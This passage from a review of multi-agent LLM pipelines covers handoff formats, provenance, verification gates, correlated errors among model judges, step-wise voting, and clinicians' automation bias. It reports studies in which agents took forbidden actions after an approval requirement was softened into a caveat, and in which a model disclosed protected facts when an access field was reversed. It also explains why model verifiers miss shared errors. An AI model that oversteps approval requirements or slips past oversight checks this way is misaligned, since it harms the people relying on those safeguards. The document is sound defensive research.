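Bu and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own remedy. When they gave each model the whole problem in a single call instead of a pipeline, the model usually did at least as well. The first three columns below give accuracy without a fault, and the last two give the percentage points that full re-grounding added.

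| Model | Strict pipeline | Re-grounded pipeline | Single call | Gain without fault | Gain with fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 87% | 83% | +30 | +39 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69% | 81% | 82% | +12 | +38 |
| Phi-4 | 83% | 83% | 78% | −1 | +39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 38% | 52% | +18 | +23 |

The single call beat the strict pipeline on three models, and the difference on Phi-4 could be chance. Splitting the task apparently made most of these pipelines much less accurate even without a fault. On Qwen3-14B, re-grounding helped the fault-free pipeline almost as much as the faulted one, so its benefit may have come largely from restoring accuracy lost to splitting.

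That can't be the whole explanation, because re-grounding did not help the healthy Phi-4 pipeline but added 39 points to the faulted one. The evidence is clearer in a second pipeline with three stages (understand, solve, answer). Without a fault, this pipeline was about as accurate as a single call on all four models, so the split had done little harm to undo, and re-grounding changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points. With a fault, re-grounding added between 18 and 43 points. Re-grounding therefore repairs upstream errors as well as the damage from a bad split.

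A later stage that can see the whole problem and solve it again does the work of a single call, but with a possibly misleading message in its input. This remains a practical objection to relying on later stages for correction. Qwen3-14B's faulted pipeline failed on 45 problems regardless of how many stages saw the original problem, and a single call solved 29 of those.

### When splitting is still worthwhile

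Theory also gives a reason to expect losses at handoffs. By the data processing inequality, a message written from a source can't contain more information about the source than the source does. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) uses this result to argue that splitting work among agents wastes information when single-agent and multi-agent systems get the same number of reasoning tokens. In its experiments with questions that require combining several facts, single agents matched or beat the multi-agent systems. In *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend* (2026), a pipeline that used one model in every role also took 3.24 times as long as a single call, and dividing the work into roles did not improve accuracy.

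However, the inequality concerns only what information is available, and a model may use a long input badly. For example, a pipeline by He et al., in which a small model condensed hospital records for a larger one, scored higher than GPT-4o did when it read the full records.

According to *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), splitting a long task among fresh agents reduces errors only if the handoffs add less error than the task's length would. An agent tends to do worse as its task gets longer, while a fresh agent avoids this but loses something at the handoff. Suppose a fresh agent gets 1% of steps wrong, a single agent's error rate climbs towards 5% on a long task, and each handoff adds 3 percentage points. Giving every step to a new agent results in a 4% error rate, so splitting is better once the task is long enough. If each handoff added 5 points, splitting would never be better. The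 paper cites a million-step task that other researchers completed without an error by splitting it into single steps.

Whether it helps to split work among agents also depends on the structure of the task. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) found that general-purpose multi-agent methods did worse than a single agent on two coding benchmarks, where each step depends closely on earlier ones. Splitting looked more useful on a benchmark of research reports, where agents can investigate separate questions.

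A pipeline may also be necessary for reasons other than accuracy. One stage may need tools or permissions that another shouldn't have, or the material may not fit into one call. The research firm might want a separate extractor to reuse the figures in many reports. In such cases a single call isn't a real alternative, and it's more useful to ask what to put in the handoff.

### An upstream opinion fades when later agents have the evidence

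A later stage can rework a maths problem to find the right answer, but Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, studied judgments with no agreed answer. Chains of three agents judged whether an elected official should be recalled in each of 32 cases in Taiwan. Every agent received the same official evidence. The first agent also saw a small set of public comments slanted towards one side, and each later agent received its predecessor's verdict, confidence and reasons.

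Hsu and colleagues measured opinions on a scale from −1 to 1 and compared each chain with an identical one in which no agent saw the comments. The comments moved the first agent by 0.171, about half a step on the seven-point scale it answered on. The shift fell to 0.105 at the second agent (61% of the first agent's shift) and 0.078 at the third (74% of the second's), a total reduction of 54%. With only three agents, the experiment can't show whether the shift would eventually disappear.

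When every agent saw the comments, the average shift at the second and third agents was 0.032 higher. Yu and colleagues found a larger difference of the same kind in their experiments with altered input texts, where an error did far more damage when every agent read it. Access to sources helps only if the sources are good, so re-grounding should not mean forwarding everything the first agent read.

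The later agents seem to have partly returned to their own reading of the evidence. Hsu and colleagues call this *re-anchoring*. In 366 of 576 handoffs, the incoming verdict differed from the one the receiving agent gave when it had only the official evidence. The receiving agent moved away from the incoming verdict in 42% of these cases, and on average it went about a quarter of the way back to its own. Its corrections were larger when the disagreement was larger, but they grew more slowly than the disagreement.

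When they disagreed with the sender, receivers also repeated its verdict exactly more often if it was the same model (76%) than if it was a different one (53%). This is a weak reason to use different models at neighbouring stages, because the shift at later agents averaged 0.116 in single-model chains and 0.079 in mixed chains, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### The verdict and the reasons

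Hsu and colleagues then changed what the first and second agents passed on. The table gives the average drift of the second and third agents from the verdicts they gave on the official evidence alone. (The baseline differs from the one above, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.)

| What the next agent received | Average drift |
|---|---|
| Verdict, confidence and reasons | 0.097 |
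| Reasons only | 0.067 |
| Verdict and confidence only | 0.021 |

The written reasons carried most of the influence. They may have persuaded the next agent by argument, by tone, or by stating the verdict in words, and the experiment can't separate these. A reviewer who searched the reasons for claims taken from the comments would have found very little, because only about 5% of the reasons written by agents that had seen the comments repeated such a claim. Agents that repeated none still shifted by 0.147.

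Removing reasons from every handoff would be a mistake, because it reduces the influence of good upstream work as well as bad. Gong and colleagues found that even messages with wrong conclusions sometimes contained the right answer in their reasoning. Withholding reasons makes most sense when the next stage has the sources and must judge independently. A stage that continues a long piece of work usually needs the reasons.

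### Free text or fixed fields

Short free-text summaries tend to lose qualifications more readily than facts. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 scenarios in which a conversation contained facts that the next agent needed and phrases that limited their use, such as "not confirmed" or "for the coordinator only". They then had three models summarise each conversation in at most 25 words. On a scale where 1 means everything survived intact, the facts scored at least 0.97 with every model, while the limiting phrases scored between 0.56 and 0.69. Most of these scenarios concern privacy, but a summary could lose the scope of a number in the same way, by keeping "$440 million" and dropping "largest division only".

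A handoff can also mention a requirement without making clear that it is binding. In Sun, Wang and colleagues' *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), a reviewer correctly noted that an action needed approval, but later summaries and plans often turned this into a caveat. The researchers gave 64 such handoffs to each of two agents, which recognised the requirement in 6.2% of runs and took the forbidden action in 85.2%. They then restored four fields: a stop label, the condition the agent had to wait for, the person who could resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. With these fields, the agents recognised the requirement in 99.2% of runs and never took the forbidden action.

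The stop label mattered most. When the researchers restored only the other three fields, recognition reached just 40.6%, but it stayed above 90% when they left out any one of those three instead. The experiment's design partly explains the high failure rate before the repair, because the agents had instructions to treat an explicit stop as binding and a caveat as optional. A real agent might take a caveat more seriously.

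A field helps a later stage only if its contents are correct. When Wang and colleagues gave agents a correct field listing who was allowed to see each fact, GPT-5-mini disclosed no protected facts in 48 runs, but it disclosed them in 44 when they reversed the field's contents. If an extractor wrote "total revenue" in the scope field beside a division's figure, the error would be harder to notice.

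The format of a handoff matters less when the receiver can inspect the work itself. *Handoff Debt* (2026) interrupted coding agents and had other agents finish the work, starting from the code alone or with added notes. When a Qwen agent took over from another after the first test result, it solved 48% of tasks with the code alone, 53% with a free-text summary, 55% with structured notes and 56% with the full record of the earlier work. When the takeover came after the first edit, structured notes gave no improvement over the code alone. In the tests by Wang and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues, the agents depended much more on the handoff, which probably explains why its wording mattered so much.

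### Provenance

*Provenance* is a record of where a claim came from and what supports it. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) passed claims through a chain of five agents. The claims had too little evidence to confirm or refute them. Each agent had to write a short "verified" summary for the next, although none received any new evidence. In one version the agents passed on plain text, and in the other each claim came with fields for its support status, source, evidence and history. The table shows the results for chains that used the same model at every stage.

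| | Plain text, first agent | Plain text, fifth agent | With provenance, first agent | With provenance, fifth agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that kept their meaning | 75% | 63% | 98% | 97% |
| Share of unsupported added detail | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The fields kept the claims stable, though most of the difference was already there after the first agent. Separating a claim from its supporting information may simply have encouraged agents to copy the claim. The same fields would also carry the incorrect "$440 million" through five stages unchanged. A provenance mark helps correct an error only if a later stage follows it back to the source and finds a mismatch.

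Provenance marks can also get lost. Between 84% and 94% of outputs kept complete provenance, depending on the stage. If failures at different stages were independent, only about 60% of claims would keep a complete record through all five stages.

A model can also invent a source, so it is safer for software to create the record. In *PCM* (2026), an agent's message includes the log entries behind each claim, digitally signed so the receiver can check them. If an agent reports that a test passed, the receiver can look for a matching result in the log. An ordinary signature on the message would prove only who sent it. In the filing pipeline, a log could prove that the extractor read $440 million in a particular row, but not that it was the right row.

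### A better handoff for the filing pipeline

The original extractor might send the calculator one sentence: "Revenue rose from $400 million to $440 million, driven by strong industrial sales." The calculator has no way to see that the second figure covers a single division, and the explanation makes the number more believable. A redesigned handoff could contain the following:

| Part | Content |
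|---|---|
| Figures | This year: $440 million. Last year: $400 million. |
| Required scope | Revenue of the whole company, for both years |
| Source of this year's figure | Page 61, row "Industrial division", copied from the filing by software |
| Source of last year's figure | Page 42, row "Total revenue", copied from the filing by software |
| Status | Extracted, not yet checked |
| Original evidence | Page 42 of the filing, with access to the rest |
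| Stop rule | Do not calculate growth until both figures match the required scope. If one doesn't, look it up in the filing. |
| Withheld | The extractor's explanation, which stays in the log |

The calculator can now detect the mistake from the row labels. To correct it, the calculator can use the total revenue of $480 million on page 42, which gives growth of 20%. The writer should also receive page 42, because the calculator can make errors of its own.

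Each part of the handoff helps catch a different kind of error. If the extractor had chosen the right row but misread the number, the labels would look correct, and the downstream stage could find the error only by checking the page. If the filing itself contained the wrong number, the firm would need a second source to catch it.

The calculator might also detect the mismatch and use $440 million anyway. Gong and colleagues' receivers still copied wrong answers when told to put the evidence first, so the stop rule is not enough if it is only an instruction to a model. Comparing two row labels with a required scope is simple enough for a program, which can hold back the figures until both labels match the scope.

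## Where should checks go, and what should carry them out?

A program that compares row labels is one kind of gate. The research firm could put it between the extractor and the calculator, or check only each finished report.

### The value of a gate

The choice depends on how much loss each gate prevents, how much harm it does and what it costs to run:

value = (errors caught and corrected × loss avoided per error) − (right outputs damaged × loss per damaged output) − cost of checking

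Suppose a wrong report costs the firm $100. In the original pipeline, 60 of 1,000 extractions are wrong, and each has a 0.6 chance of spoiling the report, so correcting one avoids an expected loss of $60. A program at the first handoff corrects 45 of them, wrongly replaces ten of the 940 right figures, and costs 20 cents per filing:

early gate = 45 × $60 − 10 × $60 − $200 = $1,900

The alternative is a language model that compares each finished report with the filing, at $1 per report. By then there are 60 wrong reports, from errors at all three stages. Suppose the model corrects 30 of them and spoils ten of the 940 right ones:

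late gate = 30 × $100 − 10 × $100 − $1,000 = $1,000

The early gate does better with these numbers, but the late gate would do better if it corrected more than 39 of the 60 wrong reports. The late gate can catch errors from every stage, while the early gate cannot prevent the 24 wrong reports whose errors start with the calculator or the writer.

Each gate also changes the value of the other. With the early gate in place, only 39 reports are wrong. If the late gate still corrects half of them and spoils ten right ones, it loses the firm about $50. The early gate could also be worth less than $1,900, because later stages already repair 24 of the 60 extraction errors. If the 45 errors it corrects include all 24, it prevents 21 wrong reports instead of 27, and its value falls to $1,300.

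### Gates in a financial pipeline

*The Hallucination Snowball*, by Singh and Pawar, compares early and late checks in a pipeline that resembles the filing example. A researcher agent copies figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer writes up the results, and a reviewer checks the text for consistency without seeing any source. After the researcher finished, Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures across 140 questions, changing dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

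They first measured how easy the errors were to find in each agent's output. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without any source, and a program compared the figures with reference values.

| Output checked | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the program | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

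The largest drop came when the analyst turned the figures into calculations. To check a growth rate, a verifier has to work back to the two numbers behind it.

Part of the decline may simply be because some altered figures are no longer in the text for a judge to find. In a second experiment, with a different model, nearly 40% of the altered figures had disappeared from the final report even without any checks. The error may remain, though, in a ratio calculated from a missing figure.

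The second experiment compared three versions of the pipeline: one with no checks, one with a check after the reviewer, and one with a check at each of the three handoffs. All the checks were programs that matched figures against reference values.

| | No check | End check | Gates at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered figures still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of altered figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
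| Writing quality, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

### Does timing decide?

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of verification matters more than whether a pipeline verifies at all. However, their gates passed corrections to the next agent, whereas their end check could only detect errors. Because the end check couldn't change the report, the 2.3-point difference between using it and having no check is probably just variation between runs. The experiment therefore shows that correcting errors early is much better than not correcting them, but not that it is better than correcting them late.

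A fairer end check could fix the report or send it back. It could probably have removed many errors, since the program in the first experiment still found 67.1% of them in the reviewer's output. Late correction would take more work, though. Replacing $440 million with $480 million in a finished report would leave the wrong growth rate and the explanation of why the company is slowing down, so the calculator and the writer would both have to run again.

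The design also favoured the first gate, because every altered figure was already present when that gate ran. Errors that the analyst or writer made on their own didn't count. All the checks also had reference values to compare against, which a working pipeline wouldn't have. The gates raised only one false alarm in 266 interventions, and a gate that had to find the right row in a filing would probably raise more.

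If the three gates in *The Hallucination Snowball* failed independently, only 10.6% of the errors, the product of their miss rates, would get past all of them. The actual share was 23.1%. (The paper compares its prediction with the 16.2% of figures that survived to the final report, but that is a different quantity. An agent may drop a figure that no gate caught, or keep one that a gate flagged.)

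The first gate missed about 85 errors, and the other two together caught only about five of those. Independent gates with the same miss rates would have caught about 48. All three gates ran the same kind of program against the same reference values, so a program that fails to match "71200" with "$71.2B" at one handoff is likely to fail again at the next.

The third gate's miss rate of 89.3% is also misleading, because it seems to be calculated from all 346 errors, including those already removed. Only 24.6% of the altered figures were still in the writer's output when that gate ran. It flagged 10.7% of the original total, which is more than 40% of what was left.

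Repeating the gates may have helped in another way. The first gate flagged 75.4% of the altered figures, but 70.2% still appeared in the analyst's output. The analyst may often have repeated a figure despite the correction, leaving the second gate to flag it again. After the second gate, 24.6% of the altered figures remained, compared with 65.9% at the same point without gates. Singh and Pawar recommend prioritizing the first gate, but they didn't test a pipeline with only that gate.

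Finding an error also didn't guarantee a good correction. In 87 of the 266 interventions, the wrong figure disappeared but the next agent didn't put in the right one, which left a gap in the report. Singh and Pawar think this explains most of the lower quality score. But the score differed by 0.28 between the version with no check and the one with an end check, which should have produced equivalent reports, so much of the drop may be noise.

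### Checking the last stage first

Ro and colleagues give nearly the opposite advice. Their system, Sherlock, verifies the last stage first, then the first stage, then the middle stages in order of how many inputs they combine, until it reaches its budget. They chose this order because last stages looked most sensitive in their fault-injection experiments. However, the design of those experiments favours the last stage, much as Singh and Pawar's favours the first handoff.

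The two systems also use different checks. Sherlock's verifiers can return a revised output, so a check on the last stage can correct the final answer. That check can also catch errors from any earlier stage if they are still visible.

Starting checks at the first handoff makes sense when early errors are common, later stages don't have access to the sources, and errors become harder to find as agents build on them. All three conditions hold in the filing pipeline. Starting at the last stage makes more sense when the verifier can check the final answer directly against the task, as it often can in coding, or when most of the difficult work happens there.

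Placing verifiers in Sherlock's order gave higher accuracy than placing the same number at random or at even intervals. Ro and colleagues did not compare Sherlock's order with one that starts at the first handoff.

It makes sense to limit the number of checks, because using a single verifier on a single output could multiply the running time by up to 28.9 and the cost by up to 53.2. The most expensive verifiers weren't always the most accurate, and some made the results worse. One method looks for the majority view among several answers to the same question. On a set of tool-use tasks, accuracy was 65.8% without any check, 71.4% when a judge model picked one of the existing answers, and 39.7% when the same model wrote a new answer from them. Ro and colleagues found that this model often ignored the required format when it wrote its own text.

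Sherlock therefore chooses a verifier for each task. A small trained model predicts which verifier has the highest value, which is the gain in accuracy minus the cost times a weight that the user sets. This resembles the formula for a gate, except that the gain in accuracy already accounts for right answers that become wrong.

To save time, Sherlock lets later stages start before the verifier has finished. In the filing pipeline, the calculator would begin work on $440 million while a verifier was still rereading the filing. If the verifier changed the figure to $480 million, Sherlock would *roll back*, which means discarding the calculator's work and running it again with the new figure. If m is the chance that the verifier leaves the output unchanged, then

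expected waste = (1 − m) × cost of the stages that ran ahead

In instruction following, mathematics and coding, verifiers often left more than 60% to 80% of outputs unchanged, so starting the next step before the check finished usually saved time. On average, Sherlock delivered the final verified result 22% to 49% sooner, depending on the benchmark.

Rollback has two weaknesses in a pipeline like the firm's. For some tasks, Sherlock rolls back only if the old and new outputs have few words in common. "Revenue was $440 million" and "Revenue was $480 million" are almost identical by that measure, so the calculator's wrong result might stay. Ro and colleagues found that such measures didn't work for mathematics or code, so for those tasks Sherlock always rolls back when the verifier changes an output. Rolling back also can't undo an action outside the pipeline, such as sending the report to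 a client.

Sherlock improved accuracy by an average of 18.3% over workflows without verification, and its checks cost 26.0% less than those of another method that searches for good workflows. Some of the improvement may come from giving part of the work to a stronger model, since the main model had 8 billion parameters and one of the verifiers used a model with 70 billion.

### Programs and tests

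Programs take less compute than other verifiers, and they give the same verdict every time. *VReAct* (2026), which proposes a design for agents with built-in verification, notes that the verdict isn't necessarily correct. A program passes any output that is wrong in a way its test doesn't cover. The firm's label check would catch "Industrial division" where "Total revenue" should be, but it would pass a figure from the right row and the wrong year.

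*VReAct* checks outputs with programs and asks a model only the questions that no program can answer. It also limits how many times a verifier can reject an output. When a stage reaches the limit, the system gives no answer and reports which check failed, instead of passing on its best attempt.

*NOMOS* (2026) turns a company's written policies into rules that a program applies whenever an agent tries to take an action, such as changing an airline booking, and compares the program with a language model doing the same job. The program took about three millionths of a second per decision. The language model, which read the conversation to make its decisions, required 347 calls over 250 simulated conversations, and agents' task success did not differ significantly between the two. When a model running on local hardware did the checking, agents completed 16% of tasks on all five attempts, compared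 with 32% when the program did it.

A program suits this job because the policies already state what is allowed. For many errors in a report, there is no such rule to check against. For example, no simple program could decide whether "weak demand in Europe" is a fair explanation of falling revenue.

### Asking a model to check

For checks like that, the firm could use the model that wrote the text or a different one. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. They measured a verifier's usefulness by its *gain*:

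gain = share of accepted answers that are right − accuracy without the verifier

Suppose a verifier accepts 920 of the extractor's 940 right figures and 20 of its 60 wrong ones. It accepts 940 figures in total, of which 97.9% are right, so the gain over the extractor's 94% is 3.9 percentage points. A verifier that accepts everything would judge 94% of the figures correctly, close to the first verifier's 96%, but its gain would be zero. The measure assumes that the extractor can keep trying until the verifier accepts a figure, so it is an upper limit on the improvement.

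Models gained the least from checking their own answers and the most from having them checked by a model from a different family (a series of related models, such as Llama 3). Models that solved the problems better were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or closely related models. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers one accepted when checking the other.

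One reason self-checking adds little may be that newer models already do it. Qwen3 models used phrases like "let me check" in 96% of their solutions and DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

How much verification helps also depends on the task. It helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles. A finished Sudoku is far easier to check than to solve, but checking a fact from memory takes the same knowledge as answering the question.

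### Why a second model is not an independent check

Even a verifier that uses a different model tends to miss some of the same errors. For example, if the extractor misreads a confusing table, a verifier that reads the table the same way will approve the result. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* assumes that whatever caused an error also affects the verifier with probability ρ, in which case the verifier misses the error. Otherwise, it catches the error with probability q, so it catches q(1 − ρ) of errors overall. With q = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, it catches 40% of errors, compared with 80% if ρ were 0.

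*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* also points out that a verifier uses computation that the stage could have used for its own work. A check is worth adding only if it reduces errors more than giving that computation to the stage would.

Two verifiers can miss many of the same errors. In Singh and Pawar's data, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 95 of the 346 altered figures in the researcher's output, and DeepSeek-V3.2 missed 84. Multiplying the two miss rates, which assumes the misses are independent, predicts that about 23 altered figures would get past both models. In fact 45 did, almost twice as many.

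This overlap in errors extends across many models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap also biases models used as judges. A judge that graded other models' answers against its own overrated weaker models, because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct, and underrated better models, because it marked their right answers wrong when its own answer was wrong.

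Choosing a verifier from another company doesn't solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better. They express the overlap as an effective number of independent judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The main group had ten judges, made by giving each of five small open models two different prompts. The average correlation between judges was 0.206, so the ten together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

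GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. With an error rate of 8% and this correlation, a second judge would also be wrong in about 60% of the cases where the first was wrong, compared with 8% if the two were independent.

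The errors of strong models from different companies overlapped about as much (0.42) as those of strong models from the same company (0.40). This seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' advice to choose a model from a different family. However, they tested smaller models, and the three strong judges may have been wrong mainly on items that were mislabeled or hard for all of them. Rao and Callison-Burch also found that errors stayed correlated when they switched to the companies' more powerful models.

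The strong judges shared far fewer errors with the small open models (0.07). Adding five of these to six strong judges doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But independence isn't enough if the added judges are often wrong. On that benchmark, a majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, while three strong judges alone reached 93.3%. On a second benchmark, where the strong models did much worse, the mixed group did best. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to measure which judges share errors before combining them.

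In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so the right answer was often in the minority.

Giving the verifier different evidence may therefore catch more errors than changing the model. At the first stage of Singh and Pawar's pipeline, GPT-4o had only the researcher's text and found 72.0% of the errors, while a simple program with reference values found 91.9%. GPT-4o could only judge whether a figure looked plausible, and a company's reported costs can easily be 15% too high and still look normal.

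### Voting at every step

Repeated sampling from a single model can work very well when the model's errors are mostly random. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move counts as failure.

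A new agent handled each move. It received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and it returned the next move and the new position. The system sampled answers until one had k more votes than any other. If each sample is right with probability p and all the wrong samples give the same answer, which is the worst case, then

P(vote is right) = 1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]

The chance of finishing the puzzle is this probability raised to the power of the number of moves. With p = 0.999, the chance is practically zero without voting, about 35% with k = 2 and 99.9% with k = 3. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3 with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and the whole solution had no errors.

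Reliability on this scale took fairly few samples because the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Most steps needed just three.

The method also discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding them helped mainly by reducing the number of steps where the first two samples were both wrong. Errors were still not fully independent, and one step took 18 rounds of voting.

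This task was unusually favourable to voting because the prompt supplied the strategy, every step had one clearly correct answer, and a short program could have solved the puzzle. Voting helps only when the right answer is more common than any wrong one. In the filing pipeline, a confusing table might lead the extractor to choose the wrong figure, $440 million, in 70% of samples. Requiring a lead of three votes would then lower its chance of choosing the right figure from 30% to 7%.

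Shared errors also limit how much extra samples can help. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* gives an example in which each sample is wrong 5.5% of the time and errors have a correlation of 0.12. If the correlation comes from occasional failures that affect every sample at once, voting cannot bring the error rate below about 0.7%, however many samples are used. At that rate, about half of 100-step runs would contain an error.

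### Passing risk estimates along the chain

Checking every output takes a lot of resources, so it would help to know which are most likely to be wrong. A model's own uncertainty gives some indication, but it can be low even when the model is calculating from a wrong figure. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, estimate each agent's risk of error partly from the risk of the agent before it.

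For every handoff, their method reads the sender's message and the receiver's response and estimates two effects on the receiver's risk: one if the sender was right, and one if it was wrong. It then weights them by R, the sender's estimated risk:

receiver's log-odds of error = own evidence + (1 − R) × effect if sender is right + R × effect if sender is wrong

Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of an error divided by the chance of no error. Suppose the calculator's own evidence gives log-odds of −2, which is a 12% risk. The extractor's effect on this figure is −0.5 if the extractor is right and +2 if it is wrong, and each effect is weighted by its probability, with R as the chance that the extractor is wrong. With R = 0.1, the total is −2.25 and the calculator's risk is about 10%. With R = 0.7, the total is −0.75 and the risk is 32%. The second effect can be negative, for instance when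 the response shows that the receiver noticed and corrected a mistake. In a longer chain, the calculator's risk becomes R for the writer.

Ganguly and colleagues tested this with four-agent systems of small Qwen3 models on three sets of questions. Using the exchange between agents to predict whether the final answer was wrong raised the AUROC by about 0.05 on average, compared with using only the final agent's uncertainty and text. In sequential chains, carrying the risk forward from earlier agents raised the average AUROC from 0.631 to 0.655. Early stages therefore provide useful information about the risk of a wrong answer, but the estimate is still weak, since it would rate a wrong answer as riskier than a right one only about two times in three.

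The method also needs past runs where each agent's answer is known to be right or wrong. It can score a handoff only after the receiver has responded, so it can't stop an error from reaching the next stage. Ganguly and colleagues suggest using the scores to decide which runs to repeat or defer. The firm could use them to choose which finished reports a person should compare with the filing.

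## What happens when clinicians and AI systems work in sequence?

A person who checks an AI system's output is also a stage in the chain, with a repair rate and a harm rate. Clinical researchers have studied how people perform as checkers, often by giving doctors wrong information from an earlier stage and counting how many follow it. They describe the risk as *anchoring*, which means giving too much weight to early information and adjusting too little afterwards, or *automation bias*, which is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it.

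### A triage note about heart failure

Early information can mislead people at later stages even when no stage uses AI. In an emergency department, a triage nurse writes down the reason for a visit before a doctor sees the patient. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) examined 108,019 visits to US veterans' hospitals between 2011 and 2018 by patients with heart failure who arrived short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung that calls for different tests.

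The nurse's note mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of visits. The table compares these visits with the others, adjusting for patients' medical histories and differences between doctors.

| | Note mentions heart failure | Note does not |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for a clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time until that test | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Given a blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
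| Clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Clot diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

The last row suggests that the note didn't help predict the risk of a clot, so it shouldn't have affected how often doctors tested for one. That estimate is uncertain, but even at the favourable end of the range, the risk would have been only about a fifth lower for patients with the note, while doctors tested them a third less often. Doctors seem to have found the clots eventually, so the error was corrected at later stages, after a delay.

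The evidence for a delay in diagnosis rests on few cases, despite the size of the study. Only about 4,400 visits had a note that mentioned heart failure. Before adjustment, doctors diagnosed a clot in the emergency department in about two of those visits, compared with the roughly 11 expected at the rate for the other visits.

The nurses' notes were not randomly assigned, so the doctor could be following the patient and not the note. For example, a patient who thinks it's "my heart failure again" may tell both the nurse and the doctor. Ly and Song (2023) agreed in their reply to critics, *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, that controlled experiments would be useful. The word "anchoring" may also be too strong. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (2026) explains that the classic experiments showed that even random numbers shift people's estimates. A nurse's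 note is usually relevant, so a doctor who gives it some weight isn't necessarily making a mistake.

Ly and colleagues suggest giving doctors the patient's symptoms instead of a diagnosis. Similarly, the redesigned handoff for the filing pipeline passed on the source and withheld the extractor's explanation.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the system was simulated, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the system seem credible. The researchers chose 12 of the next 40 to be wrong.

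The table gives the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly. The carry-over factor is the difference between the two percentages.

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Carry-over factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.60 |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.57 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.37 |

Experience raised the share of wrong suggestions that radiologists corrected from about 20% to 46%, but it hardly affected how often they changed right suggestions to wrong ones. All three groups did this with about a fifth of the right suggestions, so the radiologists weren't simply copying.

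These factors may be too high because the radiologists never read the mammograms without a suggestion. If the 12 with wrong suggestions were harder to read, radiologists would have done worse on them anyway. The 30% rate of wrong suggestions also makes the overall damage look large. Inexperienced radiologists would average about 62% correct at that rate but 77% if only 5% of suggestions were wrong, provided they responded to the suggestions in the same way. But people who rarely see a system fail may check it less carefully.

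An AI system can also mislead readers by failing to mark a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment in which such omissions lowered the median reader's sensitivity, the share of cancers found, from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that readers also spent less time looking at these cases. They seem to have gathered less evidence, unlike the language models that Gong and colleagues studied, which often cited the right passage before following a wrong message.

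### Wrong advice from a language model

Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the experimenters put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

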